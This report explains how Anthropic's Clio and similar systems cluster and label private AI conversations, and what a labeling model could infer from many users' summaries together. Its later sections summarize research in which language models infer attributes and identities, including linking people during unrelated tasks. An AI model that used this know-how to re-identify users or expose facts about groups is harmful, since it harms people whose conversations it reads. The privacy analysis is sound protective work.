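# Cluster labeling in AI conversation monitoring: what a model learns when it reads many users' summaries at once

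## What is a cluster-labeling step, and why do developers use one?

Cluster labeling is a step in the automated analysis of large text collections. An algorithm sorts the texts into groups of similar items, called clusters, and a language model then reads a sample from each cluster and writes a name and short description for it. Companies that run AI assistants use this step to learn what people ask the assistants to do. The texts in that case come from private conversations, and a single call to the model can include material from dozens of users.

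The best documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's design and includes many of its prompts. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic let three outside research groups run studies through it under that name. Most of the research literature still uses the name Clio.

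### Why not just read the conversations?

Users send millions of messages a day, too many for any team of human reviewers to read. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't solve the other problems: people tell assistants sensitive things about themselves and their employers, and the reading is repetitive and sometimes distressing. A model can do the work cheaply. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs roughly $49, including $45 to summarize each conversation individually.

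Clustering can reveal uses that a developer didn't anticipate. If the developer instead writes a list of categories in advance and has a model count the conversations in each, every use not on the list ends up under "other", and the count doesn't show what those uses are. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's plain-language account, contrasts such top-down methods with a bottom-up search that derives the categories from the data. The clusters found this way included dream interpretation, disaster preparedness, crossword hints and counting the r's in "strawberry", the last of which a developer would be unlikely to list in advance.

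Unexpected uses can also be harmful. Clio grouped many requests, from many different accounts, for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a filter that judges one conversation at a time would have missed the pattern. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were part of a coordinated spam operation, and removed them. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper that proposes a rival design, starts from the same need to discover topics automatically, because new topics, software and news events keep appearing in AI conversations.

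Developers still use fixed categories alongside clusters. Anthropic's June Economic Index report (2026) sorts conversations into more than 30 preset types of output and uses clusters of requests for finer detail. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) recommends preset categories for measuring how common something is, since two runs over the same data produce different clusters. It recommends clusters for a qualitative picture of what each category holds. Only open-ended questions need a labeling step, because the system tallies multiple-choice and numeric answers. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, a Stanford study that applied 17 questions to 249,834 Claude conversations. They sorted how users treated the assistant's output into a handful of preset categories and left the question of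 what users had asked for open, which produced 185 clusters under nine broad headings.

### The stages, in order

Clio begins with a sample of conversations. For each one, a model answers a question, such as what the user's overall request was. It answers in at most two sentences and is instructed to leave out personal details. Tamkin and colleagues call this answer a facet, though "conversation summary" is a plainer term.

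The next stage turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A small specialised model, trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, computes the list. Clio's embeddings have 768 numbers each, so every summary becomes a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A summary about repairing a dishwasher should land closer to one about a washing machine than to one about translating a poem. Which conversations end up close together depends heavily on the question put to each one. A question about the topic groups conversations by subject, while a question about the user's style of prompting arranges the same conversations differently.

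An algorithm called k-means then divides the points into groups. The analyst chooses a number of groups, $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ centres in the space. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until little changes. In effect it looks for centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ that make

$$\sum_i \min_j \lVert x_i-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

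small, where $x_i$ is the embedding of summary $i$. The points that share a centre form a base cluster. Anthropic keeps its values of $k$ secret, because they would show abusers how much coordinated activity could pass without forming a cluster of its own. It also admits that conversations spread out continuously and don't fall into neat clumps, so the borders between clusters are partly arbitrary. And k-means gives every point a home, including the odd ones that resemble nothing else.

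Clio keeps a cluster only if it exceeds minimum numbers of both conversations and distinct accounts. The account minimum matters because one busy user could fill a cluster alone. In *Clio*, a blog note on the release, Willison (2024) gave the goal as at least 1,000 users per cluster. Anthropic writes in its 2026 appendix that it also merges some clusters that are too small to pass, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities.

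At this point a cluster is a set of record numbers and a position in space, which an analyst can't use. The members have to be read to find what they have in common, and since the system is meant to keep people from reading them, a model does it. In this labeling call, the model receives a sample of summaries from the cluster, along with some from just outside it for contrast, and writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. Cohen and colleagues call the pipeline "arguably convoluted and lossy" because one model writes rich text, the embedding reduces that text to numbers, and another model then tries to reconstruct a meaning from the resulting groups.

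Another model call, the privacy auditor, rates each label from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies no one), and Clio removes clusters whose labels contain private information. A large run can leave thousands of labels, so the last stage, hierarchy building, groups them under broader ones. Claude reads batches of about 40 related labels, proposes more general headings, merges duplicates across batches and assigns each label to the heading that fits best. It then renames each heading to suit the labels assigned to it. Clio repeats this until no more than a few dozen top-level headings remain.

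The labels are mostly accurate, at least in the company's own checks. Staff who reviewed 100 clusters from ordinary Claude conversations found that 99% had accurate titles and that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there. In a second test, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category. The figure fell to 84% for artificial conversations on harmful topics. These tests cover only what a conversation is about. Anthropic warns in the 2026 appendix that nobody validated the system in that paper on questions of judgment, such as how a user felt or whether the assistant behaved well.

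### One conversation, from request to top label

Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with WildChat, a public dataset of about a million chats collected by offering free access to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. One user, who played the Roblox game Jailbreak, asked why their crew would want to play ranked three-against-three matches while the top crews were online, and told the assistant to skip generic points about improving skill.

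The conversation summary preserves nearly all of this. It describes a user who wants reasons, besides skill improvement, why their crew in the game Jailbreak might take on top crews in ranked 3v3 matches. Its base cluster is labeled "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings". One level up, the label is "Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies", and at the top it is "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment".

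Two things in this example bear on privacy. The summary names the game, although Clio's published instructions for summaries forbid proper nouns, so the instruction does not always hold. And most of the detail disappears at one particular point, between the summary and the base label. The crew, the match format and the name of the game are all there in the summary, and all gone from the label. A labeling model that received this summary in its sample would have had those details in front of it while it wrote a phrase that contains none of them. (By the middle level the label has also drifted, since the player had no interest in the sports business.)

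The name of a popular game identifies nobody. But the same route is open to details that might.

### What a model has in front of it

A language model's context is the text available to it during one call: the instructions, any material the developer has inserted, and the words the model has produced so far. The model can relate any part of this text to any other part, but it can't draw on material from a different call unless someone inserts it again. The stages of Clio differ widely in what they let the model compare within one call.

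| Stage | What does the work (2024) | What goes in at one time |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize | Claude 3 Haiku | One conversation |
| Embed | all-mpnet-base-v2, a small embedding model | One summary |
| Group | k-means | All the embeddings, as numbers |
| Discard small groups | A count | Totals of accounts and conversations |
| Label | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Summaries of many conversations |
| Audit | A Claude model | One cluster label |
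| Build the hierarchy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Many cluster labels |

The labeling call is the only stage where a language model reads descriptions of many separate people's conversations together. The summarizing model reads one conversation in full, with no others to compare it with. K-means processes every record at once, but it works on numerical coordinates rather than text. Hierarchy building also pools text, but that text consists of labels, which have already lost most of the detail.

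The labeling model needs to read many summaries together because a name has to fit the whole group. If it read one summary at a time, it could not distinguish shared features from those of a single user. To contrast the cluster with its neighbours, it also needs both sets of summaries in the same context.

The task also calls for a capable model. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, notes that the labeling model is typically large because it must process a long context. In the 2024 configuration, Haiku, a small and cheap model, wrote the summaries, and Sonnet, a stronger one, wrote the labels. So the model that read summaries from the most people was also the one best able to notice connections between them.

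Those models are now at least two product generations behind. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it planned to keep moving Clio to its latest models, and it presumably has, but its August 2026 appendix doesn't name them. The appendix confirms that the system still embeds summaries and groups them with k-means, and it describes the prompts as substantially the same as in 2024. Shao and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a later model, to try out their questions on WildChat, but that doesn't establish what Anthropic runs on its own data. The summaries may look much as they did in 2024, but a stronger model can infer more from the same text, so not knowing the model makes it harder to estimate what a labeling call could infer.

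### What the call can infer, and what gets out

In this report, what a model "learns" is whatever it could conclude from the summaries in its context during a labeling call. The call does not adjust the model's internal parameters, as training would.

A model can infer things from a cluster's summaries that the label it writes doesn't reveal. Suppose three summaries in a cluster concern layoffs at a hospital, and each mentions a different detail: the size of the town, a recent merger, or the ward that is closing. A model that reads all three might conclude that they describe the same hospital, and might even be able to name it. But if it labels the cluster "Draft letters about workplace disputes", an analyst who sees only the label learns nothing about any hospital.

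The labeling model can also disclose information with hardly any inference, just by repeating a phrase. In 2026 Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from published clusters. They identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because cluster descriptions can carry over distinctive wording from a tool that many users share.

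Clio scrubs personal details from summaries to reduce the private information that the labeling model receives. An auditor then checks the finished label, and analysts can see only clusters that meet a minimum size. Nothing restricts the connections the model makes among the summaries it receives. Tamkin and colleagues measured private information in raw conversations, summaries and finished labels, but they scored each text separately. Even if every summary is harmless by itself, those scores can't show what a model could work out from fifty of them together.

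## What does the model read in each call?

In Clio's 2024 configuration, the model reads 100 conversation summaries in each labeling call. Fifty are a random sample from the cluster being named, and fifty come from just outside it. Tamkin and colleagues published this prompt nearly in full, along with the prompts that build the hierarchy. These prompts and the paper's cost estimate let us work out roughly how many conversations the text in each call represents, and how much of each conversation it preserves.

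### The labeling prompt

The prompt presents the summaries as a group of related statements. Claude describes the group in the past tense, then names it. The template also has a slot for extra requirements, which depend on the question Clio applied to each conversation. If the question was what the user requested, the name must be a command, such as "Brainstorm ideas for a birthday party".

Much of the wording calls for detail. The description should be specific to this group, and so should the name, though the name should reflect most of the statements and not only one or two. Anthropic gives "Help with homework" as a name that is too general and "Assist with high school math homework" as a better one. It also tells the model to describe harmful or sensitive topics without hesitation, since "specificity is necessary for monitoring". The printed text contains no instruction to leave out personal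 details, although Tamkin and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the model receives one.

The model gets very little besides the summaries. The prompt template has no slot for account identifiers, dates or the conversations themselves, and it doesn't include the cluster's size. The model therefore has no direct way to tell whether two summaries came from the same person. Some may, because Clio samples conversations, not accounts. If one user held 10 of a cluster's 100 conversations, about five of the fifty summaries would come from that user. Their wording might suggest a shared source, but nothing in the prompt would confirm it.

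Anthropic also writes the first words of the model's reply, which lead straight into the description, so the model can't write out its reasoning first. Three of the four hierarchy prompts, by contrast, give it a "scratchpad" for that purpose. The model could still connect two summaries while composing the label, but there would be no written record of the connection unless it appeared in the label itself.

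A second call on the same cluster could return a different name because the fifty summaries are drawn at random and the model's word choice is partly random. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and Anthropic sets it to 1 for this call, compared with 0.2 for writing the summaries.

### Summaries from outside the cluster

For the contrastive summaries, Clio takes the 50 closest to the cluster's centre among those that k-means assigned to other clusters. Since k-means assigns every summary to its nearest centre, each of these is even closer to another cluster's centre.

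One cluster in the paper is titled "Refactor and improve existing code structures and classes". A request to rework a game's rules engine belongs in it, but a request to track down a memory fault in a graphics-processor program doesn't. A model that saw only the refactoring requests might call the cluster "Help with code", which fits both. Including the memory-fault request as a counterexample gives the model a reason to pick the narrower name.

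Because of the contrast examples, half the summaries in each call describe conversations outside the cluster that the model is naming. The published description doesn't say that these must come from clusters large enough to be kept. Some summaries will appear in several calls, because a conversation where three or four clusters meet can serve as a contrast for each neighbouring cluster. A conversation deep inside its own cluster may never be used as a contrast.

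### Building the hierarchy

Before the language model reads anything in a round of hierarchy building, the embedding model turns each label's name and description together into numbers, and k-means groups the labels into "neighborhoods" that average 40 labels each. Tamkin and colleagues split the labels because all the names and descriptions might not fit into Claude's context at once.

Claude then does the rest in four kinds of call.

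1. It reads the names and descriptions in one neighborhood and proposes broader headings. It also reads the nearest clusters outside the neighborhood, so that a theme on the border is neither missed nor counted twice.
2. It reads the headings proposed for all the neighborhoods and merges those that overlap. This prompt lists names only.
3. It takes one cluster at a time, with its description, and picks the best heading from the merged list. Clio shuffles the list for each call so that its order doesn't bias the choice.
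4. It reads the names of the clusters that ended up under a heading, and writes a new name and a two-sentence description for that heading.

The number of headings shrinks by the same ratio at every level. If $n_l$ is the number of clusters at level $l$, and $L$ is the number of levels including the base, then

$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}}=\left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

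With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top headings and three levels, the ratio is $0.01^{1/2}=0.1$, which puts 100 headings in the middle. A fourth level would raise the ratio to about 0.215 and give two intermediate levels, of roughly 215 and 46. These are loose targets. The prompts let the model return anything from half the requested number to one and a half times as many. (The paper's text states the range as $n_l \pm 1.5\,n_l$, which would permit a negative number of clusters, so the prompts are the better guide.)

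In the merging prompt, Anthropic again encourages detail by suggesting that the model consider naming a heading after a technology or tool if many clusters concern it. In both the proposing and merging prompts, Anthropic states a slight preference for headings that clearly describe harmful behaviour.

### A run of 100,000 conversations

The paper's cost estimate assumes 100,000 conversations in 1,000 base clusters, grouped under 100 mid-level headings and 10 top-level ones, so a base cluster holds 100 conversations on average. The table follows such a run up to the middle level. Its cluster counts, sample sizes and neighborhood size are published, and the other figures are calculated.

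| Call | Number of calls | What one call reads | Conversations behind that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a base cluster | 1,000 | 100 conversation summaries | 100 |
| Propose middle headings | About 25 | About 40 names with descriptions, plus some neighbours | At least 4,000 |
| Merge the proposals | 1 | Roughly 100 names | 100,000 |
| Assign a base cluster | 1,000 | One name with its description, and about 100 headings | 100,000, though only one cluster in any detail |
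| Rename a middle heading | About 100 | About 10 names | About 1,000 |

Clio repeats the last four steps to get from 100 middle headings to 10 top ones. This time, two or three calls are enough to propose the headings, and each call covers around 40,000 conversations.

The base calls have room for 50,000 summaries from inside the clusters, which is half the sample. The share is lower if cluster sizes vary, since a cluster of 30 can't fill 50 places. There is room for another 50,000 contrastive summaries, but many of these repeat summaries that the model reads in other calls. If all clusters were the same size, the model would read at most about three quarters of the summaries across all calls. The remaining conversations count towards a cluster's size, but no language model reads their summaries next to other people's.

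Real clusters may be much larger than this. If a cluster held 1,000 conversations, the labeling call would still include 50 of its summaries, or one in twenty. Any one user's summary is less likely to appear in the call when the cluster is larger, but the model still has 100 summaries to compare.

At each higher level of the hierarchy, the model reads about more conversations in less detail. The six conversation summaries that Tamkin and colleagues print as examples average 28 words, ranging from 24 to 36. In a proposing call, the model reads a name and two sentences, perhaps 50 words, for every 100 conversations, or half a word per conversation. In the merging call, which covers everyone in the sample, it reads a name of about ten words for every 1,000 conversations, or a hundredth of a word per conversation.

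The paper's token count doesn't fit this account. A token is the unit of text a model processes, usually a word or part of one. The cost table lists an assumed length of 100 tokens per summary and a total of 1.0 million input tokens for labeling all the clusters. At that length, 100 summaries make 10,000 tokens per call, and 1,000 calls make 10 million. The listed total allows only 1,000 tokens per call, enough for ten summaries and no instructions. Even if the summaries were as short as the printed examples, the total would be nearly 4 million.

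The estimate of 18,000 input tokens for the hierarchy also looks low. The 1,000 assignment calls alone would need around a million, because each includes a list of about 100 headings.

Tamkin and colleagues call the table a rough estimate. At the listed price, 10 million labeling tokens would raise the cost of the whole run only from $49 to about $76. The discrepancy matters more for privacy, because a call with ten summaries would combine summaries from far fewer people than a call with a hundred. The prompt description is more precise than the table and includes how Clio selects each set of fifty summaries, and a factor of ten is an easy mistake to make in a cost table. So 100 summaries per call is more likely, though the paper doesn't settle it.

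### Is labeling the only call that pools users?

When Claude proposes, merges, assigns or renames headings, its context contains text derived from thousands of people's conversations, and sometimes from the whole sample. These calls could in principle reveal something that no labeling call could. For example, two clusters in different neighborhoods might both mention the same unusual tool, and the merging call is the first in which both mentions could appear together.

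In the published design, the model reads texts about different individual conversations together only in the base labeling call. The calls that identify a conversation's language or score its harmfulness each cover one conversation. A detail about one user can reach the hierarchy calls only if it appears in a base cluster's name or two-sentence description. To reach the calls that merge and rename, it must appear in a name.

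### How accurate are the labels?

Anthropic's reviewers went through 5,904 conversations in 183 clusters and judged whether each cluster's title matched its contents. Titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters of ordinary conversations and 96% of the 83 clusters of conversations that safety filters had flagged. When a title for flagged conversations was inaccurate, it usually described the type of harm too generally.

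About 3% of conversations don't clearly belong to their cluster, so a random sample of fifty would include about one or two of them. This is presumably one reason the model is prompted to choose a name that reflects most of the statements.

The pattern reverses higher in the hierarchy, where titles were accurate for 95% of the headings over ordinary conversations and 99% of those over flagged ones. A heading can still repeat a label from lower down. One WildChat user wanted to create a father character in a modified version of Minecraft, and the conversation's base label is "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design". Its top-level heading has exactly the same words, but the heading between them is worded differently. Clio writes new names at each level, and the renaming prompt doesn't show the model the names above that level or more than one level below it.

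The reconstruction test, in which Clio placed 94% of artificial conversations correctly, is a weak test of how precise the labels are. Tamkin and colleagues let Clio summarize, group and label the conversations, then gave it the 20 true categories and had it assign each base cluster to one of them. Errors at every stage count against the score, and random guessing would get 5%. The result was steady across 15 languages, from 92.7% for Georgian to 95.4% for English. But the categories are broad, such as "financial planning and investment", so even a vague label would often be enough to put a cluster in the right one.

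The score on harmful topics was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to engage with such material, which may have lowered both the quality of the test conversations and Clio's performance on them. Some of the 18 categories also overlapped. When the researchers ran Clio a second time without giving it the true categories, most of the headings it produced were sensible. However, it put a large share of the geopolitics questions under the accurate but nearly useless heading "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

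All of these tests check whether a label fits its cluster. A label could fit well and still contain a phrase from a single user, and the tests would not count that as an error.

### When the model writes the categories itself

A model can also derive the categories directly from the summaries, without clustering. *TnT-LLM* (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024) did this at Microsoft with conversations from Bing Copilot, a chat-based search engine.

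Their system first has a model summarize each conversation in about 20 words. It then splits the summaries into batches of 200. From the first batch, the model writes a list of categories with names and descriptions. For every later batch, it reads the current list together with 200 new summaries, judges how well the list fits them, notes the problems and revises the list. A last call checks the format and quality of the result. Wan and colleagues compare this to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, which adjusts the network a little after each batch of data:

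$$\Theta_{m+1}=\Theta_m-\eta\,\nabla L(\Theta_m)$$

Here $\Theta_m$ is the list of categories after $m$ updates, $L$ measures how badly the list fits the batch, and $\eta$ sets the size of each change. This is only an analogy, since the model rewrites the list without computing a gradient.

Each context covers more conversations than Clio's, though the lengths are similar. Two hundred summaries of 20 words make 4,000 words, compared with about 2,800 in a Clio labeling call. Wan and colleagues had 9,592 conversations left after filtering and used 60% of them to build the categories, enough for about 29 batches. Clio labels each base cluster in isolation, but here each call updates the list from earlier batches. By the final update, the context holds 200 summaries and a list based on more than 5,000 others.

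Two features of the Microsoft system limit what could leak from this. A filter removed details such as addresses and phone numbers from the conversations before any model summarized them. And the finished lists were very coarse: 10 kinds of user intent and 25 subject areas, with names like "Food and Nutrition". It would be hard to fit anything about an individual into a list like that. (A second filter removed harmful conversations altogether, so the system couldn't have found the kinds of abuse that Anthropic looks for with Clio.)

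Wan and colleagues compared their method with one much closer to Clio's. They grouped conversations with k-means, sampled 200 from each cluster, and had a model write a label for each cluster from the summaries. Three of the researchers, who didn't know which method had produced which label, judged the labels on 200 English conversations. For each conversation, they chose between its assigned label and a random one from the same list. The batch method with GPT-4 did best in most comparisons. The clustering method did reasonably well on subject areas but poorly on user intent.

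That weakness probably applies less to Clio. The clusters in this comparison came from embeddings of the conversations, which mostly capture the topic. Clio clusters on the answer to a specific question, which can be about the user's request. The comparison does show that a labeling model can't fix a bad grouping, because it only names the clusters the algorithm produces.

The stronger model, GPT-4, also labeled the same clusters consistently more accurately than GPT-3.5-Turbo, which often described the subject when the instructions asked for the user's intent. Both models date from 2023, so this particular gap matters little now, but it supports using a capable model for this step.

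The judges agreed only moderately on whether a label was accurate. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.48. Tamkin and colleagues give no such figure for their review of titles. Their reviewers had an easier task in one respect, since they could see the whole cluster, but the 99% figure still depends on the reviewers' own sense of what counts as accurate.

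Later work still uses the batch method. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), which tests ways to categorize software engineering material, uses it as a state-of-the-art baseline and splits the input into 20 batches to fit the model's context. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) adapts it to chat logs and brings back k-means, but to mix topics rather than separate them. The program clusters the summaries first, then fills each batch by taking one from every cluster in turn, so that each call covers the whole range of topics.

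In Clio, the summaries that share a context come from people who all asked for much the same thing. If two colleagues each ask an assistant about the same dispute at work, Clio is likely to put their summaries in the same context, whereas a batch drawn evenly from all topics usually won't include both.

### An open copy of Clio

Anthropic hasn't released Clio's code, but outsiders can inspect Kura, an open-source library whose developers present it as a simple reproduction of the Clio paper. The source code in Kura's *API Reference* includes the default labeling prompt, which copies Anthropic's almost word for word. Kura's prompt also fills in the slot for extra requirements with five rules about how to phrase a name. One is to avoid names too specific to represent many statements, and none mentions personal details.

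Clio samples fifty summaries from a cluster, but Kura's code passes all of the cluster's summaries to the labeling function, so a larger cluster puts more people's summaries into one context. Kura adds only 10 contrastive summaries by default. Its developers consider these crucial for making cluster names specific, and their documentation shows how to raise the number to 15 or 20. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, writes both the summaries and the labels by default. Kura keeps merging clusters until at most 10 remain at the top level.

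Any company with a log of chatbot conversations can run this kind of clustering, and the clusters can be tiny. The sample output in Kura's *Clustering* guide includes clusters of 19, 11 and 3 conversations. The smallest is named "Help troubleshoot React TypeScript Redux issues", which lists three pieces of software.

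## What could be inferred from many users' summaries in one context?

A model that reads fifty summaries from one cluster could draw four kinds of conclusion that go beyond any single summary. It could conclude that several accounts are coordinated, infer a fact about a group such as a firm or a town, narrow down who one person is, or recognise that two conversations came from the same person.

No published experiment has measured how often a model makes any of these inferences during an ordinary labeling call. Nobody has reported asking the model at the labeling step what it could infer, although this would be easy to test on public chats with an open copy of Clio such as Kura. Clio has helped to uncover real cases of coordination, but much of that work relied on account records and human staff. Everything else here is extrapolated from other tasks, where the model usually had more text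 about each person and instructions to identify or match people.

### Accounts that work together

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases of abuse that Clio helped to find. One was the search-engine spam operation. Another was a large cluster of sexually explicit role-play in which many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure. In the third, several high-traffic accounts were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases.

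The paper doesn't specify which part of the system supplied each clue. But the labeling prompt has no slot for account identifiers or traffic figures, so any clues of those kinds came from elsewhere in the system.

| Case | What summaries and a label could show | What only account records could show | What staff established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-engine spam | Many requests for keywords on one topic | The requests came from many accounts | The accounts were coordinated |
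| Explicit role-play | The role-play, and perhaps the shared prompt structure | The conversations came from many accounts | The accounts were coordinated and systematically broke the rules |
| Resold access | Probably very little | Several accounts produced a large amount of traffic | The accounts were reselling access |

The role-play case is the hardest one in which to separate what the summaries showed from what the conversations showed. A two-sentence summary of a user's request would probably lose the structure of a complex prompt, though a summary of the user's prompting style might keep it. Staff may also have noticed the structure only when they investigated the cluster, since authorized reviewers can read the conversations behind a suspicious cluster. Anthropic removed the accounts because they were coordinated, as it doesn't generally remove an account for a single piece of explicit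 content.

The embedding and clustering stages also helped. Several of the operations varied their wording enough to get past a filter that looks for matching strings, but the embedding still placed their summaries close together.

A labeling model would have difficulty detecting coordination by itself. K-means has already grouped the summaries by similarity, so fifty similar requests in a cluster are normal, whether they come from a spam network or from students with the same homework. Similarity is evidence of coordination only when the summaries are much more alike than their topic explains, for example if forty of them mention keywords for the same obscure brand of garden shed. Even then, the model couldn't tell whether the requests came from forty accounts or one.

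### Facts about a group

A cluster can also contain scattered pieces of a fact about an organisation, a place or an event. Suppose the following six invented summaries all appear in a cluster of people who want help with job applications.

1. The user wanted a résumé for a bottling supervisor with eleven years at a family-owned brewery.
2. The user wanted a cover letter for a brewery worker who hoped to stay within commuting distance of a small harbour town.
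3. The user wanted a résumé for an accounts clerk at a drinks manufacturer who had spent the autumn preparing the books for an outside buyer.
4. The user wanted advice on explaining a job search in an interview, because their employer had told staff not to discuss the plant's future.
5. The user wanted a cover letter for a brewing laboratory technician whose contract would end in March.
6. The user wanted a résumé for a delivery driver whose routes to pubs along the coast would stop after the winter.

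None of these summaries contains a name, and each could describe many workplaces. Together, they suggest that a family-owned brewery in a small harbour town is quietly being sold and may close around March. Someone with a list of breweries could probably guess which one.

The guess could also be wrong, since the six people might work for four different employers and the model has no locations or account details to check it against. A false rumour about a real brewery could do as much damage as a true one if it spread.

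This is a problem of group privacy, which concerns what data reveals about a community or organisation even when it reveals nothing about any particular member. Tamkin and colleagues list it among the risks that remain despite Clio's safeguards. Their definition of private information also covers small groups, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. But each brewery summary would probably get an acceptable score on their privacy scale.

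Protecting individuals doesn't solve the problem, because the other five summaries would still suggest that the brewery was in trouble even if the accounts clerk had never used the assistant. That inference would also affect colleagues who had never used it.

In the nearest documented case, Imperial College specialists linked a cluster to an open-source project during their audit for Anthropic. That case doesn't show a model combining information from separate summaries.

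### One person's attributes or identity

A quasi-identifier is a detail that can't identify a person by itself but can when combined with other details. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known example, Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender together could uniquely identify 87% of the US population.

Ordinary writing is full of such details. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a short post whose writer complains about traffic near "the Industrial Area" roundabout and a mall that was crowded before Maghrib, the sunset prayer. The writer also remembers coming home from school in 2010 to watch the opening of the Asian Games. These remarks point to someone in Doha aged roughly 28 to 33. But most of the clues depend on a name. A summary written under Clio's ban on proper nouns would be something like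 "the user complained about traffic and prices", which fits almost anyone.

Pooling summaries reveals less about individuals than about groups. Combining quasi-identifiers helps identify someone only if they belong to the same person, and most summaries in a cluster describe different people. A summary that mentions a 52-year-old vet on a small island is revealing by itself, and the other forty-nine summaries in the cluster don't make it more so. The exception is when two users describe the same third person. For example, a teacher might ask how to support a pupil after an accident, while a parent asks how to discuss the same accident with the school.

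Staab and colleagues started this line of research in 2023 by showing that language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from text. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), researchers removed every explicit self-disclosure from people's AI chat logs, then had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, infer each person's age bracket, gender and country. They scored the answers with F1, which combines how often a model's answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

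| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest answer | Conventional classifier | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The model inferred country easily, but for age it typically needed 70% of a person's history before it settled on the right bracket. It relied partly on clues that the clean-up had missed and partly on stereotypes, so some of its inferences about an individual would amount to prejudice. A labeling call usually contains one short summary per person, so the age result is more relevant than the country result, and even the country result depended on a whole history.

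Naming a person is harder than inferring an attribute, because the model has to match the clues to someone in particular. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated an attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They gave a model 1,000 anonymous rating histories and a few noisy ratings from one of those users, and asked it to find that user's record. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original hand-built method. With eight ratings, both models succeeded at least 97% of the time.

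The researchers also took 40 search histories that AOL published in 2006, each with more than 200 searches, after excluding any in which people had identified themselves. A Gemini model with web access named the user in 10 cases that they could confirm from public evidence. They had picked histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, so this one-in-four rate is not an estimate for search histories in general.

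Anthropic published 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, with some details removed. Lermen and colleagues took the 33 in which scientists discussed their past research and had a model with web search try to identify each scientist. It named nine correctly and two wrongly, and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers checked the matches by hand but say they can't fully verify their accuracy. Scientists are also unusually easy to identify, because a description of a project can lead straight to a published paper.

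In another test, they split each Reddit user's film discussions into two halves and had models match the halves. Users who had given more details were much easier to match. When 90% of the matches had to be right, the method recovered 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A typical Clio summary has room for a few details at most.

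All these experiments asked the model to find or profile someone. A labeling model is asked to name a cluster, so it might never try to identify anyone. Ko and colleagues tested whether that difference matters. They built cases with an anonymized source and a second source that shared some clues, and in some of them they gave the model an ordinary analysis task without asking it to identify anyone. Claude 4.5 still linked the data to the correct person in 16 of 20 such cases. When asked to identify the person, GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20. So a harmless task doesn't prevent the inference, at least when the second source is in the context, though a labeling prompt contains no such source. Ko and colleagues also found that a privacy instruction could suppress the linking, but the model then did its main task less well.

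### Several conversations from one person

If the model could link two summaries to the same person, it could combine details from both, such as an unusual job mentioned in one and a medical condition in the other.

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, measured how well software can make such links from the prompts themselves. Some services strip the account details from people's prompts before passing them to an AI company, and the researchers wanted to know whether the company could still identify the writers. They collected more than 175,000 conversations by over 25,000 people from WildChat and from SWE-Chat, a dataset of programmers' sessions with coding agents. They then compared embeddings of anonymous conversations with those of earlier conversations by known users.

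The method correctly identified at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the SWE-Chat users and for up to about 10% of the WildChat users. In both cases, the researchers set it to wrongly match at most 10% of people who weren't among the known users. The SWE-Chat figure is based on only about 30 people. Programmers may also be easier to link because many return to the same project.

The researchers also tried grouping anonymous conversations by author without any known users to compare against, which is closer to a labeling model's position. To score a grouping, they look at each conversation $i$, the group $C_i$ that the software put it in, and the set $A_i$ of all conversations by its true author:

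$$\text{precision}(i)=\frac{|C_i\cap A_i|}{|C_i|},\qquad \text{recall}(i)=\frac{|C_i\cap A_i|}{|A_i|}$$

For each conversation, precision is the share of its group that the same person wrote, and recall is the share of that person's conversations that ended up in the group. The researchers average each over all conversations and combine the averages into a score called BCubed F, which is 1 for a perfect grouping. Standard clustering methods scored 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for random guessing.

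Pham and colleagues rewrote the prompts in a uniform style and replaced identifying details with placeholders, but neither change made much difference to how many people they could re-identify. This suggests that re-identification depended mostly on what people talked about. A summary discards a user's writing style but keeps the topic, so it might preserve some of the information that made re-identification possible.

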